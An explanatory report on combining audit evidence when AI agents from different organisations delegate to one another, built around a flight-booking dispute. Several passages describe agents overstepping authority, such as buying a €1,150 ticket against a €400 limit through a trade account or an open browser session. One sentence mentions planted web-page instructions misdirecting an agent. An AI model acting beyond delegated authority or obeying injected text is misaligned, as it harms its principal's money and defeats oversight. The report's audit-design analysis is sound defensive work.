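# Combining audit evidence across organisations whose AI agents rely on different trust roots

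## What an outside auditor has to establish when agents from several organisations act together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling other software. It can search, book, pay, or hand part of the job to another agent. If that other agent belongs to a different company, no single company sees the whole transaction. Each company records the part that passed through its own systems, and usually signs that record with its own cryptographic keys. Combining audit evidence across organisations means joining these records so that they support one conclusion about one action, typically that a person entitled to authorise the action did so. As of late 2026, no method for this joining, or composition, is widely deployed.

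*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight, gets a business-class ticket with no right to cancel, and cannot tell which of three agents went wrong. In a version with invented names and prices, Ana asks her agent, which company A runs, for a refundable return flight at no more than €400. A's agent passes the task to the agent of a travel agency, B, and B's agent passes it to the agent of an airline, C, which issues a non-refundable business-class ticket at €1,150. The ticket doesn't show which agent was at fault, because it would look the same whether A's agent dropped the price limit, B's agent loosened it or C's agent ignored it.

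Someone, perhaps a court or the bank that handles the disputed card charge, still has to decide who pays. All three companies have an interest in the answer, so whoever decides should not have to take any of them at its word. Kühlewind and Birkholz have the auditor determine whether the recorded behaviour matched the user's intent and the authorisation in force at the time, without requiring the auditor to trust the agent. The auditor reconstructs what happened after the event, and preventing a bad purchase is outside the scope of their work.

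For Ana's ticket, the auditor has six things to settle:

1. Which agent acted. The company's name is not enough, because C may run many copies of its agent, some of them alive for only a few seconds. The auditor needs the copy that issued this ticket.
2. What authority that agent held when it acted. Authority can change in the middle of a task. If Ana raised her limit to €1,200 at 10:02, the price was acceptable at 10:05 and unacceptable at 10:00.
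3. From whom the authority came, and through whom. The trail has to run from C's agent back through B's and A's agents to Ana, with no step missing.
4. For which principal the agent acted, the principal being the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. B's agent may handle thousands of customers in a day, and a permission from one of them says nothing about Ana.
5. What the agent did: the fare class, the refund terms, the price, the time of issue and the card that paid.
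6. Whether someone who trusts none of the operators can check the answers to questions 1 to 5.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, discusses nearly the same case, a trip that exceeds the traveller's budget, and regards liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. She adds a caution that bears on question 4. Establishing that an agent had authority for an action need not reveal who gave that authority, and a record of what a traveller wanted and under what constraints can reveal much more than the fact that she visited an airline's website. An auditor may therefore need proof that every step traces back to the same customer, but not the customer's name.

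### Signatures, certificates and trust roots

Most of the tools for answering these questions are old. In public-key cryptography, a company holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Software uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message, which shows that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. If A's agent signs "return flight, refundable, at most €400", B cannot later change 400 to 1,200 and still show a valid signature from A.

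Signing software normally signs a digest of the message, a short fixed-length value that a hash function computes from the message's exact bytes. Changing one character produces an unrelated digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two messages with the same digest. A digest also lets a record refer to a document without containing it. B can store the digest of A's request, and an auditor who later obtains the request from A can recompute the digest and check whether the two match. Because the digest depends on bytes rather than meaning, "€400" and "EUR 400.00" have different digests even though they name the same price.

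A valid signature shows only that whoever held the private key signed these bytes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a survey of how agents obtain and prove permission, distinguishes two things a signature might stop someone from denying: that their key produced it, and that they understood and intended the particular result. The survey describes the first as reliably provable and the second as an open problem, because a language model's probabilistic reasoning sits between the task the human approved and the final call and leaves no cryptographic trace. More cryptography would not supply the missing proof of intent. If Ana signs "a refundable flight under €400", her signature is good evidence of the limit but not evidence that she wanted the 06:10 departure her agent booked.

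A public key is a number, and nothing in it shows that it belongs to travel agency B. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a key to a name for a limited period, and the body that issues it is called a certificate authority. Anyone checking the certificate also needs to know that the authority's own key belongs to the authority. Another authority may have certified that key, and the checker can follow the certificates upwards until it reaches a key or authority that it accepts without further proof, called its trust root. Web browsers come with a list of trust roots, so a browser can check the certificate of a shop that its user has never visited.

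The three companies in the flight case may not share a trust root. A's certificates might trace back to a key that A generated itself, B's to a commercial identity provider, and C's to an authority that several airlines maintain. Each company can verify its own records. If C receives a grant that A signed, C can confirm that the signature fits the key, but it may have no reason to believe that the key belongs to A, or that A should be trusted to say what Ana wants.

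A relying party receives an agent's request and decides whether to honour it. B is the relying party when A's agent contacts it, and C is the relying party when B's agent does. Each needs to trust only the organisation whose agent contacts it, for instance on the basis of a contract. An auditor judging the whole purchase needs grounds for accepting keys under all three roots.

### Delegation and the rule against widening

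In the flight case, Ana grants authority to A's agent, which grants authority to B's agent, which in turn grants authority to C's. This ordered series of grants, from the principal to the agent that performs the action, is called the delegation chain. Each grant may narrow the authority received but never widen it, a rule called attenuation. A's agent may tell B's agent to stay under €380 or to look only at direct flights, but it may not raise the limit to €500 or leave out the word "refundable".

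Set notation makes the auditor's problem precise. Write G₀ for the set of purchases that Ana allowed, G₁ for the set that A's agent allowed B's agent, and G₂ for the set that B's agent allowed C's agent. Attenuation requires

G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀.

If the rule had held at both steps and C's agent had stayed within G₂, the ticket would fall within G₀. But it costs €1,150 and is non-refundable, which breaks two of Ana's conditions. So at least one of these happened: A's agent granted more than Ana had given it, B's agent granted more than it had received from A's, or C's agent sold something outside its grant. To find out which, the auditor needs the wording of all three grants and the time each took effect, since a later message from Ana could have enlarged G₀. A holds the first grant, A and B each hold a version of the second, and B and C each hold a version of the third.

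To check that one grant falls within another, the auditor also needs both to be written in comparable terms. Ana wrote a sentence, B's agent may have filled in a form with a field for "flexible fare", and C's systems may work with fare codes. Surapani and colleagues note that a receiver cannot mechanically verify a claim that a permission was narrowed when the two sides share no vocabulary for its scope.

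### Logs, audit records and evidence

All three companies will have logs. An ordinary log is a list of events that a company writes for its own staff, mainly to help them find faults. The company can edit the log, lose it or delete it on schedule, and it doesn't have to be readable to outsiders. An audit record is one party's stored, usually signed, account of an instruction, a grant, a decision or an action. An outsider can treat such a record as evidence only if they can tell who made it, that nobody has changed it since, and which earlier event it belongs to.

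A signature alone is not enough. If C produces a signed record reading "customer accepted business class, €1,150", it could have written and signed that record an hour after Ana complained. The record is self-attested, meaning that only the party whose conduct it describes vouches for it. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can supply useful operating data but cannot by itself give a third party evidence that its operator is unable to deny. They therefore separate the store of records from the agent and have the user's side, the agents and the services each produce their own records (of four types). For consequential actions, they add registration in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. They also permit a less demanding arrangement in which every agent keeps its own store and sends copies to the agent it deals with, but they acknowledge that this puts more trust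 in the operator.

Showing that an agent was allowed to act takes different evidence from showing what it did, and people who build these systems easily confuse the two. An access token, the credential a program presents to use a service, shows at most what its holder was allowed to do. A payment entry shows that money moved. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that traditional logs of financial transactions typically hold only events such as "payment executed", with no clear link to the approvals and grants behind them, although the rules require such transactions to be attributable and authorised. The items that might turn up in Ana's dispute fall into the same two kinds.

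| Item | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A's signed grant to B's agent: refundable, at most €400 | The holder of A's key gave this permission | Whether it matches what Ana asked for; what B's agent did with it |
| An unsigned line in B's log: "request forwarded to C" | B's staff can trace the request internally | What the request contained; whether the line existed before the complaint |
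| C's signed record of the sale | The holder of C's key stands by this account of the sale | What C's agent had received from B's; whether the sale lay inside any grant |
| The charge on Ana's card | €1,150 moved on a given day | Who authorised it, and on what terms |

The result is what Surapani and colleagues call the attribution gap, where a call carries a valid credential from a known system but nobody can connect it to a task a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, according to which only 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They treat such industry figures as indicative, and this one deserves no more weight than that.

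An auditor cannot settle some matters even with good records. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, collusion among all the operators, and whether the model behind the agent is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its user wants. If C keeps no record of the request it received, A and B cannot fill that gap by signing their own records more carefully.

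### How far standardisation has got

The Kühlewind and Birkholz document is an Internet-Draft, as is much of the technical writing on this subject, and readers can easily give that label too much weight. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit one. A draft lapses after at most six months unless its authors renew it, and they may replace it at any time. The standard notice at the top warns against citing it as anything but work in progress. An individual draft presents its authors' views. A working-group draft has at least the backing of an IETF group that has agreed to develop it, but it is also unfinished. Finished documents are published as RFCs, some of which are informational and set no standard.

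The auditing architecture is an individual draft, written by researchers at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT and intended to become an informational RFC. The current version is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. Only some of the specifications it builds on are final. OAuth, a family of protocols that give a program limited access to a service on a user's behalf, is defined in published RFCs. However, Surapani and colleagues report that its consolidated version, OAuth 2.1, was still a working-group draft on 16 August 2026, even though a widely used scheme for connecting agents to tools builds on it.

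Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the IETF to set up a working group. In an email of May 2026, signed Mirja and Henk, they circulated a draft charter for a group on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. Among the problems it lists is that interactions across organisational boundaries lack any common means of exchanging or verifying information relevant to an audit. The group would produce four things:

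- an informational description of the architecture;
- standards for the content of audit records;
- standards that extend existing protocols, such as HTTP and OAuth, so that they carry audit information;
- guidance on deployment.

The AUDIT group's charter excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks from its scope. If the group succeeds, it would therefore tell travel agency B how to write a record that C and an auditor can read, but it would not require B to keep the record or show it to Ana.

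In an early reply, Sweeney (2026), who signs as principal engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one or more steps rely on cookies, API keys (fixed secrets that identify an account) or home-made session tokens instead of OAuth. B's agent might well reach C through a login that B set up months ago, in which case C would see B's account but not Ana's grant.

New work at the IETF often begins with a Birds-of-a-Feather session, which Wood (2026), in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, describes as a first community-wide discussion of a topic that may be ready for it. Some of these sessions test whether there is enough agreement, energy and focus to charter a working group. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session of that kind, expected about 100 people, and named Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft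 as fellow proponents. She argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation frameworks each capture part of what happens, but that none offers a common way to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain, the authorisation state and the resulting action across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, twelve days before its Vienna meeting opened. The public history of the request does not include a reason.

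The session took place at the following meeting, IETF 127, which IETF Administration LLC (2025) had scheduled for 14 to 20 November 2026 in San Francisco. The IETF's published agenda allots 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of scope and charter. It excludes presentations of draft solutions and gives Kühlewind ten minutes on the architecture, starting with the difference between logging and auditing. Flanagan, writing on 1 December, mentions the session among those that discussed how to identify agents. Searches found no minutes or announced result, so it is unknown whether a working group will follow or whether the charter has changed since May. For comparison, the IETF (2026) posted draft minutes of a related session on agent communication protocols within a day in July.

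### What the survey finds about chains across organisations

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, selected from about 180 candidates. They conclude that when several organisations take part, adding fields to existing credentials is not enough, because there is no agreed account of who may vouch for what "for a chain that no single organization can assemble or unilaterally verify". In the flight case, no organisation can assemble the chain from its own records. A has Ana's instruction but cannot see C's decision. C has its own decision but only B's version of the request. B has messages from both A and C, but it cannot vouch for what happened inside either and is itself under suspicion. Even if A and C gave B all their records, B would still have to accept their keys to verify them.

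The paper presents this as an open problem. Its nearest thing to a test is a rating of three set-ups against seven requirements, among them that every action be traceable to a verified chain of principals, that grants can only narrow, and that audit records resist tampering. Two of the set-ups operate within a single organisation, and both get at least partial credit on five of the seven. In the third, an agent in one organisation passes a subtask to an agent in another, and the two share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log store. This set-up is rated "none" on all seven. The paper's review found no documented implementation of the third set-up, so the paper assembled it from what current protocols can do. The rating is therefore a judgement of a plausible design rather than a measurement of a running system. The paper also says that a "none" reflects the literature reviewed, which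 may have missed unpublished systems in production.

Their flight example suggests that crossing a company boundary worsens a weakness that already exists within a single operator. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and a booking agent under the same operator charges $847 against a ceiling of $1,500. Even in this case, they find no standardised mechanism for carrying the chain of grants from the user to the booking agent, expressing the step from "book the cheapest flight" to "charge exactly $847" in machine-checkable form, or withdrawing the authority mid-task.

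When several organisations are involved, they face questions that a single operator could settle on its own. Surapani and colleagues name four. The first is who may make claims about an agent's role, and how a company should weigh such a claim from a party it doesn't know. The second is how two companies agree on what a permission means in each other's systems. The third is whose evidence governs when the chain causes harm, and how much evidence each party must keep. The fourth is how much of the chain anyone must reveal. They judge that the building blocks exist but that nobody has combined them into a workable specification, and they expect that doing so will take governance work beyond the current scope of any single standards body.

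## Why records that are each valid may not prove the whole chain

Ana's purchase can go wrong even if every signature verifies. Suppose A's agent signs a grant to B's agent for a refundable return flight at no more than €400. The auditor verifies this signature under A's trust root. B's agent then asks C's agent for a business-class seat priced at €1,150. It signs the request with the key of B's trade account at C, a standing arrangement that lets B buy tickets for up to €5,000 each. The airlines' authority certified that key, so the second signature verifies under C's root. C's agent checks that the price is within the €5,000 limit and issues the ticket.

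C never saw the €400 limit. It checked whether B could spend the purchase amount, and B could. The auditor has two valid signatures and an accurate record of a purchase that Ana had ruled out. Stronger keys or longer signatures would not help, because nobody forged anything.

### The containment condition

The attenuation rule for Ana's three grants extends to a chain of any length. A chain of grants G₀, G₁, …, Gₙ authorises an action a only if

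Gᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Gᵢ for every i from 0 to n − 1, and a ∈ Gₙ,

with each grant read as it stood when the agent acted. Containment is transitive, so different people can check different links and the result still holds for the whole chain. But they have to be checking the same chain. The grant at the end of one link must be the grant at the start of the next.

The flight case fails at this point. H is the set of purchases that B's trade account allows. A and B can show that G₁ ⊆ G₀, and B and C can show that G₂ ⊆ H. These two facts do not establish whether G₂ ⊆ G₀, because H is not contained in G₁. H includes every ticket between €400 and €5,000, refundable or not.

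Software cannot list every possible purchase, so it has to compare the written conditions. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026), a preprint proposing a portable format for agents' permissions, gives a rule for each of four kinds of condition. The flight examples are not from the preprint.

| Condition | Rule for the later grant | Narrower | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | The ceiling may not rise | €400 to €380 | €400 to €500 |
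| Time window | The window must lie inside the earlier one | Book by Friday, then by Thursday | Book by Friday, then by Sunday |
| List of values | Permitted values may only shrink; excluded values may only grow | Economy or premium, then economy | Economy, then economy or business |
| Text pattern | The pattern may match nothing new | Routes from Madrid, then Madrid to Lisbon | Routes from Madrid, then any route |

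Madhira adds the rule that a later grant may not drop a condition. If B's agent passes on "at most €400" but leaves out "refundable", it has widened the grant, even though every remaining condition is as strict as before.

Another approach is to compute the narrower grant rather than check it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X): permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and combinations of actions that are forbidden. Combining two scopes gives

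S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

An action is allowed only if every link in the chain permits it and none prohibits it, so nobody further down the chain can remove a restriction. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that this guarantee is only as precise as the list of action types. If that list has one entry called "book flight", the rules can't allow refundable bookings while prohibiting non-refundable ones.

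### When "refundable" has no counterpart

All of this assumes that both grants use the same words. Suppose A's format has a field called "refundable", defined as money returned to the customer's card, less any fee. B's form has only the "flexible fare" box. Suppose also that four tickets are on sale for under €400.

| Ticket | Price | If Ana cancels | "Flexible" in B's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €390 | Full refund to her card | Yes |
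| 2 | €310 | No refund, but she may change the date free of charge | Yes |
| 3 | €340 | A voucher from the airline | Yes |
| 4 | €365 | Refund to her card, less €60 | No |

Ana's grant covers tickets 1 and 4. If B's agent ticks "flexible", it may buy 1, 2 or 3. This adds tickets 2 and 3, which Ana ruled out, and drops ticket 4, so neither set contains the other. If the agent leaves the box empty because no field fits, it may buy all four. If it asks only for C's fare codes that give a full refund, it may buy only ticket 1. This last translation is safe, but it excludes ticket 4, which is cheaper and which Ana would have accepted.

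The example suggests a definition. Let ⟦e⟧ be the set of actions that an expression e allows in its own vocabulary. A translation t from A's vocabulary to B's is safe for a grant e if ⟦t(e)⟧ ⊆ ⟦e⟧, meaning that the translated grant allows nothing new. For a prohibition the direction reverses, so the translation of "no night flights" must forbid at least every flight that A counts as a night flight. Two safe translations in a row are still safe, but each may remove some permitted actions, and after several companies the grant may not allow the agent to buy any ticket. Until someone has fixed t, the statement "B's grant lies within A's" has no definite truth value, even if every signature is valid.

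Somebody must therefore be responsible for the translation, and none of the three companies is an obvious choice. A knows what Ana meant but not how B's form treats vouchers. B knows its form but gains from a loose reading. C wrote the fare rules but has never dealt with Ana or A. Madhira's design assigns the task to a steward, such as an industry consortium, a regulator or a group formed by the two companies, which publishes signed and versioned tables of equivalents. A receiver must decide which steward it trusts and must refuse the request if an entry is missing or ambiguous. The steward is in effect another trust root. Each audit record would have to identify the version of the table in force, because an auditor using a later version could reach the opposite verdict. Madhira also accepts that a steward might approve a wrong entry. The software would then apply the error consistently,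 and every party's check would pass.

In some systems a language model does the translating. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes proposals that choose a token's scope by how closely its meaning matches the task. The cryptography then stops later holders from widening that scope, but it can't verify that the original scope was right.

### Trust, identity and missing records

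Trust does not carry over from link to link the way containment does. C trusts B to pay its invoices, and B trusts A to describe A's customers accurately, but that gives C no reason to believe what A says about Ana. Trust is also limited by subject, so an auditor might accept C's root for statements about fares but reject it for statements about what a customer wanted. Madhira therefore separates whether a credential is authentic from whether its issuer has standing to make that kind of statement. An auditor who confuses the two will treat B's valid signature as evidence of Ana's wishes.

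The principal can change or disappear at a boundary. A identifies Ana by her login, and B identifies her by a traveller number under A's corporate account. C records B's trade account and a passenger name, but the passenger may not be the principal, since Ana could be booking for her father. Because the three records share no fixed identifier for the principal, B could defend the €1,150 ticket by producing another customer's genuine, signed grant with a limit of €2,000. Every link would pass the containment test even though the chain began with the wrong person.

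Security engineers call a related failure the confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. B's agent risks this because it serves thousands of people with one account. Giving the agent all of its principal's permissions would fix this, but anyone who took over the agent would then have everything Ana is allowed to do. OAuth token exchange, a published method for swapping one credential for another, can express that one party acts for another, but it does not let an outsider check that the principal stayed the same through several swaps. In March 2026, Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki proposed adding a verifiable chain in an individual Internet-Draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*.

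Omitted records are harder to notice than altered ones. If Ana raised her limit to €1,200 at 10:02 and A withholds that message, the remaining records are all authentic but wrongly suggest a price breach. A signature can reveal changes to its own record but not the absence of others. Unless the records refer to each other, for example through numbering, the auditor cannot tell a missing message from one that Ana never sent.

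### Ambient authority

An agent often has ambient authority, which is access that did not come through the delegation chain. For example, A's agent may run in a browser where Ana is already logged in to the airline, with her card on file. The agent can then hold a valid €400 grant and still buy the €1,150 ticket through her open session, without presenting the grant to anyone. B's trade account is also ambient authority relative to Ana's chain, because B can use it to reach C's seats whether or not Ana has authorised anything.

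*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that states requirements but proposes no mechanism, separates three cases. An agent may use its delegated authority properly, misuse it while staying within its terms (for example, because a web page has planted instructions in its input), or act through some other path. Verifying the chain provides evidence about what the agent was permitted to do in the first two cases, but no evidence about the third. Reece therefore wants test results worded so that a pass means "the presented delegation verified", not "the delegation governed the action". A checker that cannot see or exclude other paths should return "indeterminate" on the stronger claim.

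This restriction is severe, and it seems right. Most agents that work through a user's browser would fall under it today, since the session makes them useful. Reece sees two remedies and treats both as outside the draft's scope. The agent's operator can run it with no stored credentials, or the service can refuse ordinary logins from agents, which requires it to tell an agent from a person.

### The user's permission and the owner's

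Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a dispute of that kind. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that logs in to a user's accounts, looks at products and places orders. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against entering computers without authorisation.

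On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that it did not matter whether Amazon's customers had. She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which Facebook had withdrawn permission from a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The injunction never took effect because stays blocked it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

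The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 and sent the case back. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges added that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

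The ruling is narrower than those headlines suggest. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court asked who accesses Amazon's computers and did not focus on whether Perplexity had authorisation. The court limited its holding to "access" under this statute and on this record, and left other claims open, including claims for civil wrongs. It added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now pursue the users.

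An auditor has to distinguish two permissions in this case that are easy to confuse. Ana can decide what an agent may do with her money and her account, but only the airline can decide what anyone may do on its systems. If W is the set of actions that the owner of the resource permits, the purchase needs both a ∈ Gₙ and a ∈ W. A valid chain back to Ana proves only that a ∈ Gₙ. Ibrahim and Li (2026) make the corresponding technical point about OAuth in *Overlaying Governance*, noting that a scope records what the user approved, while the server that holds the resource controls whether the action is allowed.

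The outcome also depended on where the software ran. The opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), describes an assistant that takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Amazon's servers communicated with the user's computer throughout. A court might rule differently on an agent that logged in from its provider's own data centre, so an audit record should show which machine the request came from. HaystackID, an e-discovery firm, warns that the evidence may be split between the user's device, the user's account and systems the AI provider controls.

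### Reece's seven facets and ten requirements

Reece's draft gives the fullest account of what a solution would have to do. It breaks the problem into seven facets and derives ten requirements, R1 to R10. The table pairs the facets with the requirements and lists R4 and R9 separately because neither has its own facet.

| Facet | Requirement | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents delegate to further agents | R1: anyone can verify from the conveyed authority alone that no step exceeds the one before | C can see that B's request exceeds €400 |
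| The chain crosses an organisational boundary | R2: verification works without a prior agreement specific to the interaction | C can check A's grant although the two have no contract |
| Calling back is slow and reveals activity | R3: the decision needs no live call to the originating organisation | C decides without contacting A |
| The agent acts for a particular person | R5: intermediaries cannot change the principal unnoticed. R6: both the agent's authority and the principal's own entitlements must allow the action | B cannot substitute another customer for Ana |
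| Authority must be revocable across domains | R7: revocation is authentic, and its age has a known limit | C refuses if its revocation data is too old |
| Several organisations hold the records | R8: records resist undetected alteration and combine into one account | The auditor can join the records of A, B and C |
| Some actions need a human at the time of execution | R10: evidence of approval is tied to the exact action and usable only once | Ana approves this €1,150 ticket, or nobody issues it |
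| (none) | R4: the presenter proves that it controls the key to which the authority is bound | A thief who copies the grant cannot use it |
| (none) | R9: the requirements fit existing formats and transports | Nobody has to replace their systems |

Reece marks R8 and R9 as "should" and the other eight as "must". Joining the audit records, the hardest part of Ana's dispute, is therefore recommended but not required.

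Several of the requirements conflict, and Reece calls the conflict between R3 and R7 central. If C decides without calling A, it relies on a stored list of revocations, so a withdrawal that Ana makes at 10:02 has no effect on C's decisions until C refreshes the list. R7 limits this delay but does not eliminate it. R2 is also limited, because although software can fetch an unknown company's keys, some initial step must tie those keys to a real company. Reece concedes that no mechanism removes that step. R2 and R3 together also make C's stored copy of other organisations' trust roots an attractive target, because an attacker who replaces one root can supply convincing grants for everything below it.

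R10 creates a further problem. A single-use approval must be marked as used, but a large airline runs many copies of its booking system. If two copies receive the same approval while they are out of contact, both may accept it. Reece's answer is that they must refuse when in doubt, so a network fault may cause a valid approval to fail. Worse, if a carelessly designed system marks the approval as used before it has finished checking it, anyone who submits a request that almost matches can use up Ana's approval without buying anything.

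R1 and R9 also conflict, though Reece does not list this. R1 requires a check "from the conveyed authority alone", while R9 lets each organisation keep its own formats. If A writes "refundable" and B writes "flexible", the checker needs a table of equivalent terms from outside the conveyed authority. Reece recognises this need in R10, which treats a missing or ambiguous mapping as a failed verification, but R1 has no clause about mappings. A system could satisfy R1 as written only where the organisations already share a vocabulary.

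The third and current version of Reece's draft is dated 31 August 2026 and expires on 4 March 2027. It is addressed to an IETF working group on the identity of software workloads, which has not adopted it. Reece also has an interest in the subject, having disclosed a pending patent application on authorising the actions of computational agents in *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (2026). The disclosure ties the application to the requirements section of the draft's previous version and offers royalty-free licences. Reece reports maintaining an implementation that exercises all ten requirements but has given no details so far. Two other developers reported on R10 alone, and both fell short on the clause that requires the delegated authority itself to carry the demand for human approval.

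*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026), an individual draft from July, compares a step-by-step delegation chain and an authorisation rooted in a named human against the nine requirements of an earlier version. It assumes no common operator. It treats possession of a key, delegated authority and prior human approval as separate inputs. In the flight case, B's trade account showed possession of a key, and C mistook this for delegated authority.

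### What the older theory solved

In 1993 Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin published a logic for delegation between machines. In it, a principal (a user, machine, key or group) can *say* something, and one principal can *speak for* another. If K speaks for B, written K ⇒ B, then whatever K says counts as said by B. A certificate is a statement that a key speaks for a company. A relying party can use the logic to derive each decision, step by step, from beliefs it has stated openly.

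C's decision to sell looks like this:

1. K says "issue this ticket at €1,150". (The signature verifies.)
2. K ⇒ B's trade account. (The certificate.)
3. So B's trade account says "issue this ticket at €1,150".
4. C's rule is to issue any ticket up to €5,000 that the trade account requests.

The proof is complete, but Ana does not appear in it. The logic can include her by having B quote A, who quotes Ana. This forms a compound principal, written B | A | Ana, and C's rule could require a request from that compound instead of from B alone. The logic also has a stronger form for cases where delegation has actually taken place. A precise notation for what the proof leaves out has therefore existed for over thirty years. But the theory assumes that C writes such a rule, that C can name the parties in it, and that "refundable" means the same to all of them.

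SPKI/SDSI, which merged two projects in the later 1990s, provided a way to name keys. In SDSI, designed by Ronald Rivest and Lampson, every key is the root of its own set of local names. "A's travel agency" means whichever key A has bound to that name, and "C's partner's customer" is resolved by following C's binding for "partner", then that partner's binding for "customer". This system needs no worldwide registry, so it is normal for organisations to have different trust roots.

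SPKI, which Carl Ellison and colleagues described in an experimental RFC in 1999, added certificates that grant permissions directly to keys. Each has an issuer, a subject, a flag for whether the subject may delegate further, an authorisation and a validity period. To join two certificates, the verifier checks that the subject of the first issued the second and that the first allows delegation. It then intersects the authorisations and the validity periods. Intersection cannot widen a permission, so a €400 grant followed by a €1,200 grant yields €400.

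SPKI assumed that authority starts with whoever guards the resource, as an entry in that party's own access list. This is correct for C's seats, but Ana's authority is over her money and starts with her, outside C's list. Both theories are also monotonic, meaning that further credentials can add permissions but never remove them. B has one chain from C worth €5,000 and another from Ana worth €400. B presents the chain from C, which is valid by itself and would remain valid if B also presented Ana's. The ambient-authority problem therefore follows from the logic too, since Ana's limit binds B when it buys from C only if B has no other way to buy or C's own rule requires her chain.

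### Is this ordinary federation?

A sceptic could argue that companies have handled all this for years. Under federation, organisations agree in advance to accept each other's statements about identity, as when employees log in to a supplier's site with their employer's account. Travel agencies and airlines already have contracts, credit limits and dispute procedures. On this view, the problem is familiar, and A, B and C need only lawyers and a key exchange.

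Within a closed group, federation could largely solve Ana's problem without new cryptography if a rulebook fixed one vocabulary, required each member to pass on a reference to the original customer, and obliged everyone to keep records. But federation as companies usually practise it doesn't include these rules. B and C were already federated in the flight case, and the trade account worked exactly as they had agreed. C accepted the request because of that agreement. Madhira likewise argues that federated identity can strongly establish who is presenting a request, but does not convey delegated business authority with limits that independent parties will interpret the same way.

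Reece argues that arrangements made in advance do not scale to an open market where agents from many organisations meet as strangers. With 200 organisations, covering every pair would take 19,900 separate agreements. A common hub would cut that to 200, provided that every organisation accepts the hub's rules. The argument is sound for an open market, but Reece gives no figures on how often agents do business with strangers. If most of their trade stays inside networks like those of airlines or card companies, the sceptic has the stronger case on this point.

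Madhira goes further and recommends against delegating across organisational boundaries by default. Each company should instead call the other as a service, under its own authority, and answer for its own actions. Madhira argues that a chain of signatures can show where authority came from, but not who controlled the software, safeguards and internal policy that produced the action. A chain also exposes one company's authority to a break-in at another. In the flight example, C would sell to B, B would answer to A, and A would answer to Ana. Responsibility is clearer at each boundary, and many businesses would recognise the arrangement. However, it is also the arrangement in which C checked €5,000 and never saw €400. It can settle which company owes money to which, but establishing whether Ana authorised the ticket still requires somebody to match B's purchase to A's grant.

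## Deciding whether to trust another organisation's keys

Whether C checks Ana's grant itself or leaves B to answer for it, somebody has to decide if a key carrying A's name belongs to A. Reece splits this decision into two tasks. Acquisition means getting a candidate key for an organisation that the relying party has never dealt with. Binding means establishing that the key belongs to the real organisation it names. Infrastructure can solve acquisition completely, since A can publish its keys at an address that C's software can work out, but it can only reduce the uncertainty about binding.

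Suppose C hears for the first time from something that calls itself A. C receives a public key, a signature that fits the key, a certificate that A issued to itself, and a link to a website. An impostor can generate its own key, write A's name into a certificate and copy the website, so no check on these items alone can distinguish it from the real A. To tell them apart, C needs a fact from somewhere else, such as a phone number in a printed contract, an entry in a company register or a statement from an authority that it already trusts. If C relies on an authority, it must still accept that authority's trust root on some ground other than a signature, perhaps a meeting or a list that came with the software.

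### Paying for the first contact only once

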